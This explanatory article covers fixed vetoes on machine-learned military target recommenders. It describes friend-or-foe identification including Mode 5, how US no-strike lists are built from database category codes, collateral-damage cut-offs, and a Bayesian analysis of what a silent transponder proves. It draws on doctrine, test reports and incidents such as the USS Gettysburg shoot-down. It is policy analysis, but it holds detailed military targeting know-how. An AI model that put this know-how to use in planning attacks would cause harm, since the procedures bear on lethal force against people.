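# Friend identification, no-strike lists and collateral-damage rules as hard vetoes on algorithmic target recommendations

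## What is a hard veto on a target recommendation?

Armed forces use software called *target recommenders* to find things to attack. A target recommender takes in drone footage, satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, marks the objects that look like military targets and ranks them for a commander. Many recent ones use machine learning. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) explains that people programmed the rules of earlier decision aids by hand, whereas a learned system generates its own rules from data.

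A *hard veto* is a fixed rule, applied between the recommender and the weapon, that blocks an engagement whenever its condition holds, however confident the recommending software is. The usual conditions are these: the object identifies itself as a friend, it is on the command's list of protected places, or the estimated harm to civilians exceeds a limit. Armed forces ran checks of each kind long before they had machine-learned recommenders. The newer proposal is to let those checks override a recommender.

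Speed is a large part of the reason for hard vetoes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, fuses sensor data into one picture, ranks targets, and proposes a unit and a munition to strike each one. He cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Human officers still approve the strikes, but they may approve whatever the screen shows them, a habit known as automation bias.

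### From detection to firing

Suppose a recommender using drone footage marks a vehicle beside a warehouse as an enemy mobile radar, with 94 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to the type of object. It doesn't account for whether an allied unit has parked a similar radar there, or who lives next door. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates legal qualification, classification, and identification or location for much the same reason, since a system can do well at one stage and badly at another.

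Friend identification belongs near the start of the targeting process. Before anyone plans a strike, analysts have to reach *positive identification*, the judgement from all available evidence that the object is the intended military target. The US Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which sets out these procedures for American commands, bases that judgement partly on friendly force tracking, the monitoring of one's own units' reported positions. For aircraft there is also IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer in code. The check can be run again at the weapon just before release, which is useful because a friendly vehicle may have arrived in the meantime.

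The next check uses the *no-strike list*, a command's list of protected sites and other entities that may not be attacked unless their status changes. The instruction requires staff to compare every target with the latest list before an attack. Suppose the vehicle's position matches nothing on the list, but a listed clinic stands eighty metres away. The strike on the radar passes the no-strike check, because a lawful target does not become protected by being near a protected site.

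The clinic matters for the collateral-damage limit, which nobody can check until a planner has chosen a weapon and an aim point. That choice determines the *collateral effects radius*, the distance from the impact within which the risk to civilians or their buildings exceeds a set threshold. Analysts look for protected objects inside the radius and, if they cannot keep the weapon's effects away from those objects, estimate casualties. A smaller bomb may bring the strike within the limit, so the result of this check can change while the target stays the same, unlike the results of the friend-identification and no-strike checks.

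When a staff plans a strike in advance, some of this work starts earlier. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes a US vetting step before approval, by which point a target's electronic folder must already contain collateral damage considerations. According to Just Security's *The Defense Dept's Law of War Manual*, the greater the estimated risk, the more senior the commander who must approve the strike.

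After a target is approved, there can be very few steps left before a weapon is released. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan relays a Palantir representative's example in which the software sends the target to an aircraft's fire control computer over Link 16, a military data link, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Any check that has not run before the message is sent then depends on the pilot.

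### Veto, warning and override

An *advisory warning* can use exactly the same condition as a hard veto, but it lets the operator continue. A hard veto stops the engagement unless someone with the authority to lift the block does so. An *override* is that authorised decision to engage despite the block.

Real systems are hard to sort into these categories. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which requires operators to search a circle around a proposed target for sites such as schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the no-strike list. The user chooses the radius, the other data sets and the number of checks, and Palantir's engineers stress that a human makes the decision. The search is compulsory, but the article does not describe a match as blocking a target. A command may be able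 to set the system up that way, since Palantir's *Target Workbench* brochure lists approvals for sensitive targets among the elements that users configure. In that case, whether the veto is hard depends on how the command configures the system.

The casualty limit is ambiguous in a different way. In the Joint Staff instruction, a *casualty cut-off value* is the estimated number of civilian casualties above which a strike must go to a higher authority. It stops an officer below that authority from approving the strike, but the armed force can still approve it at a higher level. The same instruction warns against making the estimate the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target, so it was plainly not meant to be a hard veto. According to Defense Daily, US doctrine dropped the cut-off value in 2018.

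An override is also easy to confuse with a change to the input. Under the US instruction, troops taking fire from a building on the no-strike list may shoot back without waiting for anyone to edit the list, which is an override. In slower cases, the command removes the building from the list, records the time and the reason, and adds the building to a target list, so the check passes. An auditor who counted only overrides would miss the official's decision that a formerly protected building could be hit.

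Strict wording does not make a rule a hard veto either. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model a set of rules for guarding a checkpoint, one of which forbids operators to override the safety constraints. But another rule depends on whether a person's intent is "ambiguous", and a second language model validates the decisions against the rules. That validation may well be useful, but a learned model still judges whether the condition holds.

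### Lists of what may not be hit, and lists of what may

A no-strike list contains what forces may not attack. The US military also keeps a joint target list of what they may attack and a restricted target list of valid targets they may attack only in certain ways. The choice between checking the no-strike list and checking the joint target list matters mainly for objects that appear on none of the lists, because the first check allows the strike and the second blocks it.

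Like the no-strike list, the rule "do not fire on anything that answers as a friend" protects only objects that have been identified. It does not block fire on an object that gives no answer, even if that object is a friend.

Logicians distinguish two ways to treat a missing fact. Under a closed-world reading, it counts as "no", so a building absent from the protected list is not protected. Under an open-world reading, it is unknown, so the building's absence from the list does not settle whether it is protected. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rule engines outside the military, requires programmers to declare which reading applies. Its sample program for controlling an agent refuses any action that the task does not explicitly grant. The checkpoint rules take a third approach to unknown people and vehicles, which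 is to identify them before escalating and fall back on defensive monitoring if their intent is unclear.

A list of permitted targets is safer than a no-strike list for anyone missing from the records. But a rule that blocks strikes on every unlisted object would also protect a missile launcher that drove out of a shed an hour ago. The US instruction makes exceptions for urgent cases like this. Another solution is to fill the list faster, and a target recommender is the obvious tool for that. Klare reports that Maven can already produce new target lists within minutes of a strike. If the recommender's nominations go onto the permitted list without independent scrutiny, comparing a recommendation with that list checks the software against itself.

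### Two ways to be wrong

A check can fail by letting through an engagement it exists to stop (a *missed veto*, or false negative) or by stopping an engagement that would have been lawful and intended (a *wrongful veto*, or false positive).

| | Check blocks | Check lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement the check exists to stop | Correct veto | Missed veto |
| Lawful and intended engagement | Wrongful veto | Correct pass |

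Whether a check has missed something depends on its purpose. A friend-identification check that passes a strike on a school has not missed anything, because it does not look for schools. The three checks therefore protect against different accidents, and often only one of them could prevent a strike on a given person.

The words "and intended" also matter, because blocking a recommendation to strike an object on a no-strike list can be a correct veto even if the strike would be lawful. Just Security points out that commanders may put objects on these lists for policy reasons.

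The table doesn't cover checks that return nothing, for example because the database connection dropped. Handschuh and colleagues insist that a failed call and a logical "unknown" stay separate results, and one pattern in their catalogue treats a missing response as a reason for caution. Software that records a dropped connection as "no match" will miss vetoes even when every entry in the database is correct.

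### The same answer every time

A deterministic rule always gives the same output for the same input. This property is useful, and anyone can test for it, but it does not make the result reliable, because the input is a radio reply, a database entry or an estimate, any of which can be wrong.

If a district has 100 protected sites and only 95 are on the no-strike list, a program that compares coordinates with the list will pass a strike on any of the other five, even if it never makes a mistake in the comparison. Rerunning the check doesn't help, because a deterministic check against the same faulty list gives the same wrong result every time, whereas repeating a noisy measurement can average out some of the error.

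*Stale data* were correct when somebody recorded them but no longer are. A ten-year-old entry for a cathedral is probably fine, while an hour-old count of people in a market may be useless. Armed forces cannot observe staleness directly, so they limit the age of data instead. Under the Joint Staff instruction, commands should use imagery no older than 90 days for collateral estimates, though the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. The instruction specifies that this limit does not set a refresh standard for intelligence databases, so a recent photograph can be paired with an old database label.

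Another weakness of the estimate is that nobody can look it up. It combines weapons tests, combat observations and computer models with assumptions about the people nearby. The instruction calls the method a "rigid process" and in the same sentence tells commanders not to treat its values as "ground truth".

A single error can also make two checks miss the same protected site. If a database labels a clinic as a barracks, the clinic will be missing from the no-strike list. The collateral estimate may miss it too, because the US method does not count a site that serves only a military function as a collateral object. An observer who saw both checks pass would take them for independent confirmation, although both relied on the same wrong label.

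People who want hard vetoes mostly know all this, but they argue that a one-line rule can be read, tested on cases with known answers and explained to an investigator, none of which is easy with a learned model. The rule also applies no matter how confident the recommender is. Handschuh and colleagues offer some evidence from civilian work. When they let a rule engine run synthetic intake interviews of up to 96 questions, it reached the right decision in all 770 runs. A language model applying the same rules by itself got 31 of 60 right at 96 questions. They also say that no one has yet measured in isolation the arrangement closest to a veto, in which a model makes proposals and rules accept or reject them.

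Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, defended a fixed casualty cut-off value as a "forcing mechanism", because setting one makes an armed force discuss before a campaign what harm it will accept.

Doubters reply that a rule with these virtues can still fail if its inputs are wrong. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues built an early "ethical governor", a separate module meant to keep a weapon within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that they called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of their research, and that their test scenarios gave the module the information it needed from the outset. Casualty limits also raise a legal doubt, because the legal test is whether the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Just Security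 stresses that the collateral estimate does not replace that judgement. A limit of, say, ten casualties would forbid some lawful strikes and allow some unlawful ones.

Another experiment in *Hybrid AI Patterns* has evidence for both sides. On simulated telephone-triage calls, a language model working alone was right in 274 of 280 runs, while the version controlled by rules was right in only 243. The errors came from the step where a model judged the callers' answers. Because the system had recorded every judgement with its reason, the developers could trace the errors to a single cause and correct it in one place, which raised the score to 278. They also knew the right answer for each simulated caller. A command that runs a no-strike check over a city under attack has records of the check, but often has no right answers to compare them with.

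## How does friend identification work, and what does silence prove?

Unlike the other two checks, friend identification uses live radio input from the potential target. Most of it is *cooperative identification*, recognising a friend by a signal that the friend sends. The signal is hard for an enemy to forge, but a radio fault at either end can leave a friend unidentified.

Radar created the need for friend identification because it could detect an aircraft at night or through cloud but showed only a blob. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes the early remedies. In 1937 British engineers ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off with a turning cam, which made the radar echo grow and shrink in a known rhythm. This worked very well for single aircraft,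 but the rhythms of several flying together would have been jumbled. Two years later the US Navy got a similar effect from rotating rods on top of a destroyer, but an enemy could easily have copied it. Engineers then turned to the transponder, which transmits its own pulse whenever it receives a query. Distinguishing between nearby craft and stopping an enemy from copying the reply are still two of the main design problems.

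### From radio query to fire control

A combat system keeps a *track*, a running record of position and movement, for each object on its radar. The radar builds the track from echoes off the object's surface. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a second radio system that works independently of the radar, as RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* explains, though operators often see both on one display.

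An interrogator on a ship, an aircraft or a missile battery sends a query toward the track at 1.03 gigahertz, and any reply comes back at 1.09 gigahertz. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that civilian and military transponders use the same two frequencies.

In the encrypted modes, friendly forces load the same secret key into their interrogators and transponders in advance, and the equipment uses it to encode both the query, called a challenge, and the reply. The transponder replies only if the challenge came from somebody with the key. Because the challenge changes, an enemy gains little by recording one reply and playing it back later. Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023) quotes the manufacturer's staff as saying that ignoring a bad challenge denies an enemy aircraft "the opportunity to squawk friendly". The same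 design keeps a friendly transponder silent if it has the wrong key.

The interrogator decodes each reply and works out where it came from, using the antenna's direction for the bearing and the delay between query and reply for the distance. Software then looks for a radar track at that position and attaches the reply to it. Until the software makes this match, the track remains unidentified even though the system has received a valid reply.

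The result then goes to the crew's display, to the fire-control software that launches the weapon, or to both. On warships with Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking radars, displays and missiles, a friendly result works as a hard veto. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO commentary by retired captain Kevin Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile shot and that the system will not fire at a target with a valid reply. But the software acts on the reply recorded for that track. If a reply is lost or misdirected at any earlier step, the veto does not trigger, even though the rule itself is working as designed.

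### What Mode 5 changed

NATO forces relied on Mode 4 from the 1960s. According to FlightGlobal, the US Navy listed the older equipment's faults as short range, replies that garbled one another, signals that faded because they arrived by several paths, and interference from civil air traffic control. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and concluded that Mode 4 "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already shown the same weakness, and the board said it was puzzled that a robust fix had never attracted enough support.

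According to Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a requirement for a replacement signal in 1995, and NATO ratified a standard for it, Mode 5, in 2002.

The new mode has much stronger cryptography. Asia Times reports that Mode 4 changed its code once a day, whereas Mode 5 changes it every few seconds, so an enemy who worked out a code would have almost no time to use it. Military Wiki adds that Mode 5 authenticates messages by the time of day. In the mid-2000s, DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had delayed certifying the cryptographic computers because the basic Mode 5 reply was vulnerable to *spoofing*, the faking of a friend's answer. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, in DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2014, listed NSA-certified encryption among the main features.

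Mode 5 also deals with the problem that the British cams could not solve. Each transponder waits a short random time before replying, which stops replies from closely spaced aircraft from overlapping. An industry statement in Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) claims that Mode 5 identifies friends better at long range, especially in close formation.

A third feature, *lethal interrogation*, is a last query that a platform sends just before it fires. A Mode 5 transponder replies to it even in standby. According to the Navy, as reported by FlightGlobal, this lets pilots otherwise stay quiet when they don't want a transmission to give away their position. Under Mode 4, a crew had to choose between hiding from the enemy and identifying itself to its own side.

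Mode 5 can also report an aircraft's encrypted GPS position, according to Military Wiki, which describes two levels of the mode, the first similar to Mode 4. In principle, the software could use this position as a second way to match a reply to a track. If the bearing and delay fit either of two aircraft flying close together, the reported position can show which one replied.

### How well Mode 5 works in practice

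DOT&E's fiscal year 2006 report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, reported that the Defense Department had no coherent plan for buying or testing the equipment. Each service ran its own programme with its own suppliers, and DOT&E saw a significant risk that some sets would not work together and would fail to prevent friendly fire.

A July 2009 trial revealed false targets, targets that swapped track identities, reliability below the required threshold and several incompatibilities with Aegis, according to DOT&E's 2009 edition. The F-15 fighters were not ready to take part, so the Navy downgraded the trial from a full operational test to an assessment.

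The full test came in late 2011. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* reports a "significant improvement" over Mode 4 and no hardware or software failures. However, bad weather cut the event short and left too little data to judge the whole system. Users had trouble loading the cryptographic keys, the batteries ran down quickly, and the anti-tamper features were easy to set off by accident. DOT&E also warned that poor integration with Aegis could "cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences". The Navy approved full production in July 2012.

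In June 2013 the services and some allies held a two-week joint exercise off the US East Coast and flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. DOT&E found that many types of aircraft, from F-15s to Army helicopters, could identify one another. Patriot and Aegis did less well and needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation, and DOT&E asked both to return for another joint test. The Aegis ship could not start its Mode 5 interrogator at first because the printed instructions were wrong. Some command systems identified aircraft by Mode 5 but could not pass the result on over Link 16 because the services had installed different versions of the message standard.

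The US military then required all systems to convert by 30 June 2020, according to Breaking Defense. RTX, which makes the equipment, says the programme office stopped generating Mode 4 keys that month.

The latest public findings come from the Navy's investigation of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The Navy released the investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Navy officer acknowledging that the IFF interoperability fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the service found it "across the board". Another officer said the Navy had since invested over 55 million dollars in correcting deficiencies in Aegis. This may not be the fault that DOT&E described in 2012, but it again affected the connection between the identification equipment and the ship's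 combat system. Cryptography does not help with that, because a friend's reply can be genuine and still never reach the person deciding whether to fire.

### Positions over a data link

Friendly units also identify themselves by broadcasting their positions. A unit on Link 16 regularly sends a Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI) message without waiting for a query. Station HYPO describes the message as a complete statement of the sender's location and identity, with limited information about its status. The receiving ship compares the reported position with its radar picture and marks the matching track as a friend.

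IFF and PPLI should back each other up because they depend on different conditions. An IFF exchange needs a clear line of sight between the interrogator and the target and working keys at both ends, while a PPLI message needs both parties to be on the same network. If the two sources failed independently and each left 2 per cent of friends unidentified, only one friend in 2,500 would be missed by both.

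That independence is easy to lose. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down from about six until just after nine on the evening of the Red Sea incident, after weeks of outages, and that the strike group had left faults in the IFF equipment mostly unaddressed. Task & Purpose quotes a statement that the ship had "material deficiencies" in both its IFF equipment and its PPLI system. Eyer suggests that both were affected because the Aegis program that handled identification was holding up Mode 5 messages, PPLI messages and electronic-warfare reports. He wrote before the Navy released its findings, so this is informed commentary, not an official conclusion. If he is right, both sources of identification depended on one piece of software, and a missing reply and a missing position message were signs of the same failure.

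A link also doesn't help a unit that isn't connected to it. The Defense Science Board wrote that the connections air-defence systems need to share and match their tracks were "simply not there", although "we tend to assume" that the systems do this routinely. It said a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

### Why a friend may not answer

The simplest reason a friend doesn't reply is that it has no transponder, which is common among ground troops. Others have one that is broken or switched off. An aircraft may also carry the wrong key or an expired one, and the difficulties with key loading in the 2011 test suggest that this can happen even to a competent crew in a hurry. Since 2020, an aircraft that can use only Mode 4 has been unable to get new keys at all. Where authentication depends on the time of day, a badly wrong clock should have the same effect as a wrong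 key.

Identification can also fail between the two radios. A ridge can block the line of sight, replies can fade or collide, and jamming or crowded frequencies can interfere. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that after a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, investigators set out to check whether the identification system had worked. It lists the large number of radar frequencies and interfering signals as one possible problem.

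Many causes of silence lie with the interrogating side. Its interrogator may not be running, as on the Aegis ship in 2013, or its display may be faulty. The Navy's list of intermittent failures on the Gettysburg, quoted by TWZ, included old IFF data left on the screen, Mode 5 returns that did not appear, and IFF data that did not match the ship's network for sharing radar tracks. According to the same investigation, the crew on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working.

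The software may also attach a reply to the wrong track, as in the 2009 trial. When a friend and an enemy are close together, this makes the friend appear silent and the enemy appear to have given a valid reply, which wrongly vetoes any attempt to shoot the enemy.

Finally, a correct identification can be lost when the radar loses the track. If an aircraft flies behind a mountain and an echo later reappears, the radar alone cannot show that it is the same aircraft. Something like this seems to have happened on the Gettysburg. Eyer says an operator had received a valid reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. When the radar picked the jet up again, the crew took it for an incoming missile.

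### What silence proves

A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would have to forge it, steal the means to make it, or benefit from a matching error. Silence has so many innocent explanations that it supports only the label "unknown". Asia Times points out that identification friend or foe (IFF), despite its name, can positively identify friends but not foes.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a silent track is hostile, based on the share of tracks that are friendly and the chance that each kind of track stays silent. In an invented example, 95 per cent of the tracks in an area are friendly and the rest are enemies. Friends give a valid reply 98 per cent of the time, and enemies appear to do so 0.1 per cent of the time. The example leaves out airliners and other neutral aircraft, which have no military codes and would make silence even weaker evidence of hostility.

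Out of 10,000 tracks, 9,500 are friends and 500 are enemies. Of the friends, 2 per cent are silent, which makes 190. Nearly all the enemies are silent, about 499.5 on average. The probability that a silent track is friendly is therefore

P(friend | silence) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.28

So more than one silent track in four is a friend, even though the system identifies 98 per cent of friends. If 99 per cent of 10,000 tracks are friendly, then with the same equipment there are 198 silent friends and about 100 silent enemies, and the probability that a silent track is a friend rises to about 66 per cent.

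If 95 per cent of tracks were friendly, only about one valid reply in 18,600 would come from an enemy.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Silence is about 50 times more likely from an enemy than from a friend (99.9 per cent against 2 per cent), so it divides the odds in favour of "friend" by 50. A silent track is therefore probably an enemy unless friends outnumber enemies by more than 50 to 1, in which case it is probably a friend. The table shows the result for several mixtures of traffic, and what would happen if better equipment cut the share of silent friends from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

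| Share of tracks that are friendly | Silent track is a friend (98% of friends reply) | Silent track is a friend (99.8% of friends reply) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 28% | 4% |
| 99% | 66% | 17% |
| 99.975% (4,000 to 1) | 99% | 89% |

The last row uses the Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friends to each enemy in the 2003 war, based on about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. The ratio compares sorties with missile engagements, not one kind of radar track with another, and a ballistic missile usually flies very differently from an aeroplane. Even so, it shows why a good system can be a poor guide when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy targets. The board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare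 failure could lead to a shoot-down.

Asking again helps only with some causes of silence, and operators rarely know which cause they face. If friends failed to reply by chance, independently each time, a second silence would cut the probability of a friend from 28 per cent to under 1 per cent. If the cause is a wrong key, every further query will also go unanswered and the probability stays at 28 per cent.

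A broken interrogator is worse. If it cannot receive replies, every track appears silent, whether friendly or not, so silence gives no information. The chance that a given track is friendly is the same as before the interrogation, which is 95 per cent in the example. A crew that believed its equipment was working would estimate 28 per cent from the same silence.

The initial estimate of how many tracks are friendly can also be wrong. Marine Corps Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already returned to the carrier. Anyone who believes that will take practically every remaining track for an enemy, and a missing reply will seem to confirm it.

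### Rules that treat silence as hostile

A rule to hold fire on anything with a valid reply uses IFF for what it can establish, which is that a target is a friend. In the first example, this rule protects 9,310 of the 9,500 friends and misses 190. A rule to fire on anything without a valid reply uses the same equipment and data, but it makes the closed-world assumption that a silent target is not a friend. It therefore turns those 190 missed vetoes into 190 attacks on friends.

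Armed forces sometimes come close to the second rule. Eyer explains that when a carrier group is under attack, the defending ships have orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The case for this order is that a cruise missile may leave a crew only a short time to decide, and a hit could kill far more people than are aboard one aircraft. If 72 per cent of silent tracks are enemy missiles, a captain who waits for certainty may lose the ship. But the argument depends on that percentage, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the air. An order that made sense in the middle of a raid can be badly wrong an hour later, when the raid is over and the jets are coming home. A fixed rule in software will not adjust unless somebody updates it for the new mix of traffic.

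In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that where the United States had overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random would probably be friendly, so its failure to respond to an identification query would probably not justify firing. Crews would need positive evidence that the aircraft was an enemy.

Such evidence comes from *noncooperative identification*, which works without any help from the target. Operators can listen for an aircraft's own radar and radio signals, or study how its spinning engine blades alter the radar echo. The second method identifies only the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport use the same one. Sharper radars can pick out an aircraft's shape, but they need a catalogue of how every type looks from every angle. For these reasons the US services agreed that no single measurement would be enough.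 Several measurements that agree can shift the odds a good deal. If a silent track also shows a sign that is ten times as common among enemies as among friends, the chance that it is a friend falls from 28 to 4 per cent in the 95 per cent example, and from 66 to 17 per cent with 99 per cent friendly traffic. The evidence still has to reach the person firing. On the Gettysburg, Eyer writes, one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it with a button instead of by voice, and the report got stuck in the computer.

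Commanders can also set aside a strip of airspace as a missile engagement zone, exclude all friendly aircraft from it, and let surface-to-air missiles treat whatever enters as hostile. If only 5 per cent of the tracks in the zone are friends who have strayed, a track that does not reply has about one chance in a thousand of being friendly. Nearly all of this safety comes from keeping friends out. Friendly aircraft have to cross the zone through corridors, which commanders must move often because the enemy can watch where the aircraft fly. The Patriot's long range made such zones harder to maintain, because in Europe its zone would have covered nearly all the airspace that fighters also needed.

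If a target recommender has already counted a missing reply as a reason to mark a track as hostile, a second program that checks for a reply and finds none adds no new evidence. The second program also has to record why there was no reply, because a track that did not answer a working interrogator is more suspicious than one that nobody queried or that the ship queried while its own receiver was down.

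## How is a no-strike list made?

A hospital cannot answer a radio query, so a fixed rule can protect it only if somebody has already recorded what it is and where it is in a database that staff or software can check. The check therefore depends largely on the analysts who fill in that database, often long before anyone plans a strike.

The Joint Staff set out the American procedure in CJCSI 3160.01B, a December 2015 instruction for government readers only. Version C followed in April 2018 and version D in May 2021. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), the outline of a US military course for analysts, cites a version E dated 31 July 2024. Some details have probably changed since 2015, but the course still includes a lesson on the no-strike process.

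### Category codes

Commands must keep their no-strike lists in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US military's authoritative record of foreign facilities. Each facility has an identification number and a *category code*, a five-digit number that identifies what the facility does. Code 43410 means a hospital, 49610 a primary or secondary school and 77612 a mosque. Related facilities have codes that start with the same digits, so a search for codes beginning with 434 returns clinics, blood banks and medical laboratories as well as hospitals.

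The Joint Staff sorts protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity. Category I, the more sensitive, covers hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. It also covers less obvious places, such as military hospitals, prisoner-of-war camps, family grave plots and facilities that astronauts depend on. Category II covers other civilian facilities, including private housing, markets, stadiums, power stations, petrol stations and banks. A place in either category can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes.

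To start a list for a country, staff search MIDB for a core set of protected codes. The search returns every facility that already has one of those codes, so analysts do not have to draw up the first version site by site. The core set differs slightly from Category I, as these examples show.

| Place | Category code | Sensitivity | Does the core search return it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 43410 | Category I | Yes |
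| Primary or secondary school | 49610 | Category I | Yes |
| Mosque | 77612 | Category I | Yes |
| Embassy | 77810 | Category I | Yes |
| Concrete dam | 43910 | Category I | Yes |
| Water tower | 43123 | Category II | Yes |
| Apartment complex | 49720 | Category II | No |
| Market | 77120 | Category II | No |
| Electrical substation | 42600 | Category II | No |

The Joint Staff calls the result of this search a "rudimentary" list. Commands may add other categories to suit the rules of engagement for an operation, and the President or the Secretary of Defense can change the categories themselves. If a command adds nothing, its list leaves out most housing, so the protection of an apartment block would depend on the collateral estimate.

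The Joint Staff recognises five types of entity that can be protected: facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual entities such as computer networks. But the two categories apply only to facilities, and the guidelines for generating lists automatically cover only entities with geographic coordinates in MIDB. Staff may have to enter a hospital's computer network by hand, for example, because procedures for recording such entities were still immature in 2015.

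### From nomination to distribution

A protected place missing from MIDB gets onto the list by *nomination*. Intelligence agencies, military units, allied forces and other government departments can nominate places. The Joint Staff considers people outside the Defense Department especially important, since they may know where an aid agency has just opened an office. Nominations are supposed to go through an online portal, but many of these people have no access to a classified database. The instruction therefore tells commands to expect information by fax, phone, email and in person, which a coordinator then enters.

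A good nomination gives the place's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, its perimeter, and how many people are there and when, if known. The nominator also proposes a category code, which determines which analytic centre receives the nomination, since each centre handles particular kinds of facility. Nominations with medical codes, for instance, go to the National Center for Medical Intelligence, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

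A protected place's outline matters because a hospital can be several hundred metres across. If the database held only a point at the main entrance, a bomb aimed at a ward on the far side would appear to land well away from the hospital. The Joint Staff asks for protected places to be located as accurately as military targets. It ranks a database of stereo images first among sources of coordinates. Satellite imagery with a resolution of five or ten metres is too coarse for the automated tools that estimate collateral damage.

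Analysts then *verify* the nomination. The centre responsible for the code confirms that it fits the place, and DIA looks for common database errors, such as inaccurate city-centre coordinates, several identification numbers for one place, numbers attached to the wrong names, and wrong category codes. The command is supposed to check for the same errors itself.

Verification takes time, so a command may add a place to the list before confirming its identity and location. The Joint Staff calls this "prudent" if the place is at risk. A mistaken entry might delay a lawful strike until somebody corrects it, but leaving out a real clinic might get its patients killed.

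The geographic combatant commander, the officer in charge of US operations in a region of the world, approves the no-strike list. The commander should appoint one no-strike coordinator to manage the process, and the staff should consult military lawyers, civil affairs officers and liaison officers from allied forces before approval. When the list is updated, reviewers may check only the additions and deletions, on the reasoning that the other entries have already been verified. This saves a lot of work on a list with thousands of entries, but a mistake missed in the first review may never be checked again.

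Once the commander has approved the list, the command *distributes* it, mainly through MIDB. Allied units not connected to the database receive it by email, through a website or in a military message. The Joint Staff warns that delays increase the risk of unintended harm. A unit that downloaded the list on Monday will not see a shelter that the command added on Tuesday, even though everyone has followed the procedure so far. The check before an attack therefore has to use the latest version.

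### Where the records are thinnest

No intelligence service can record every school and clinic in equal detail, so the instruction sets priorities. If a command has a target list, analysts focus on protected places relevant to those targets. If it doesn't, they focus on zones where the command expects to search or fight, or, if there are no such zones, on the regions it considers most important. Within urban areas, the national capital comes first, followed by regional capitals, cities with more than 250,000 people, cities with more than 100,000, cities with more than 20,000, and then everywhere else.

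Records for whole countries can also be poorer. Commanders must maintain lists for countries covered by formal war plans or similar guidance. In a footnote to the 2009 version of the instruction, the Joint Staff advised them to compile lists for other countries as needed in a crisis. It warned that they could not count on the same detail in MIDB for those countries, because analysts maintain the database according to national intelligence priorities. A war without a prior plan could therefore begin with a much weaker list.

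These priorities make sense when people choose targets slowly, because analysts can study the surroundings of each target while others are still assessing it. A target recommender may weaken this arrangement by proposing strikes on vehicles in small towns where nobody had listed a target a week earlier, and where analysts have had the least reason to look for clinics and schools. This is an inference, since the published procedure does not address it, and the size of the effect would depend on how quickly a command could assign analysts to the new areas. The share of protected places that a list covers nationwide could be a poor guide to its coverage around the targets the software proposes.

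### One database, two lists

The same MIDB records of foreign facilities supply both the no-strike list and the target lists. Whenever one of these lists changes, the command must compare it with the others for discrepancies, such as a building listed as both a target and a protected place. When new targets arise during operations, staff must also check them against the no-strike list, and they check every target again before the attack.

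The no-strike list can also appear as a layer on the digital maps that officers use to direct operations. The Joint Staff names two systems that can show it, the Global Command and Control System and the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System. Officers can then see protected places alongside satellite imagery and orders to fire, which helps when a target appears suddenly and there is no time to read through a list. The Joint Staff's instruction describes the layer's benefit as better awareness and does not require the software to block a fire order that overlaps a protected place.

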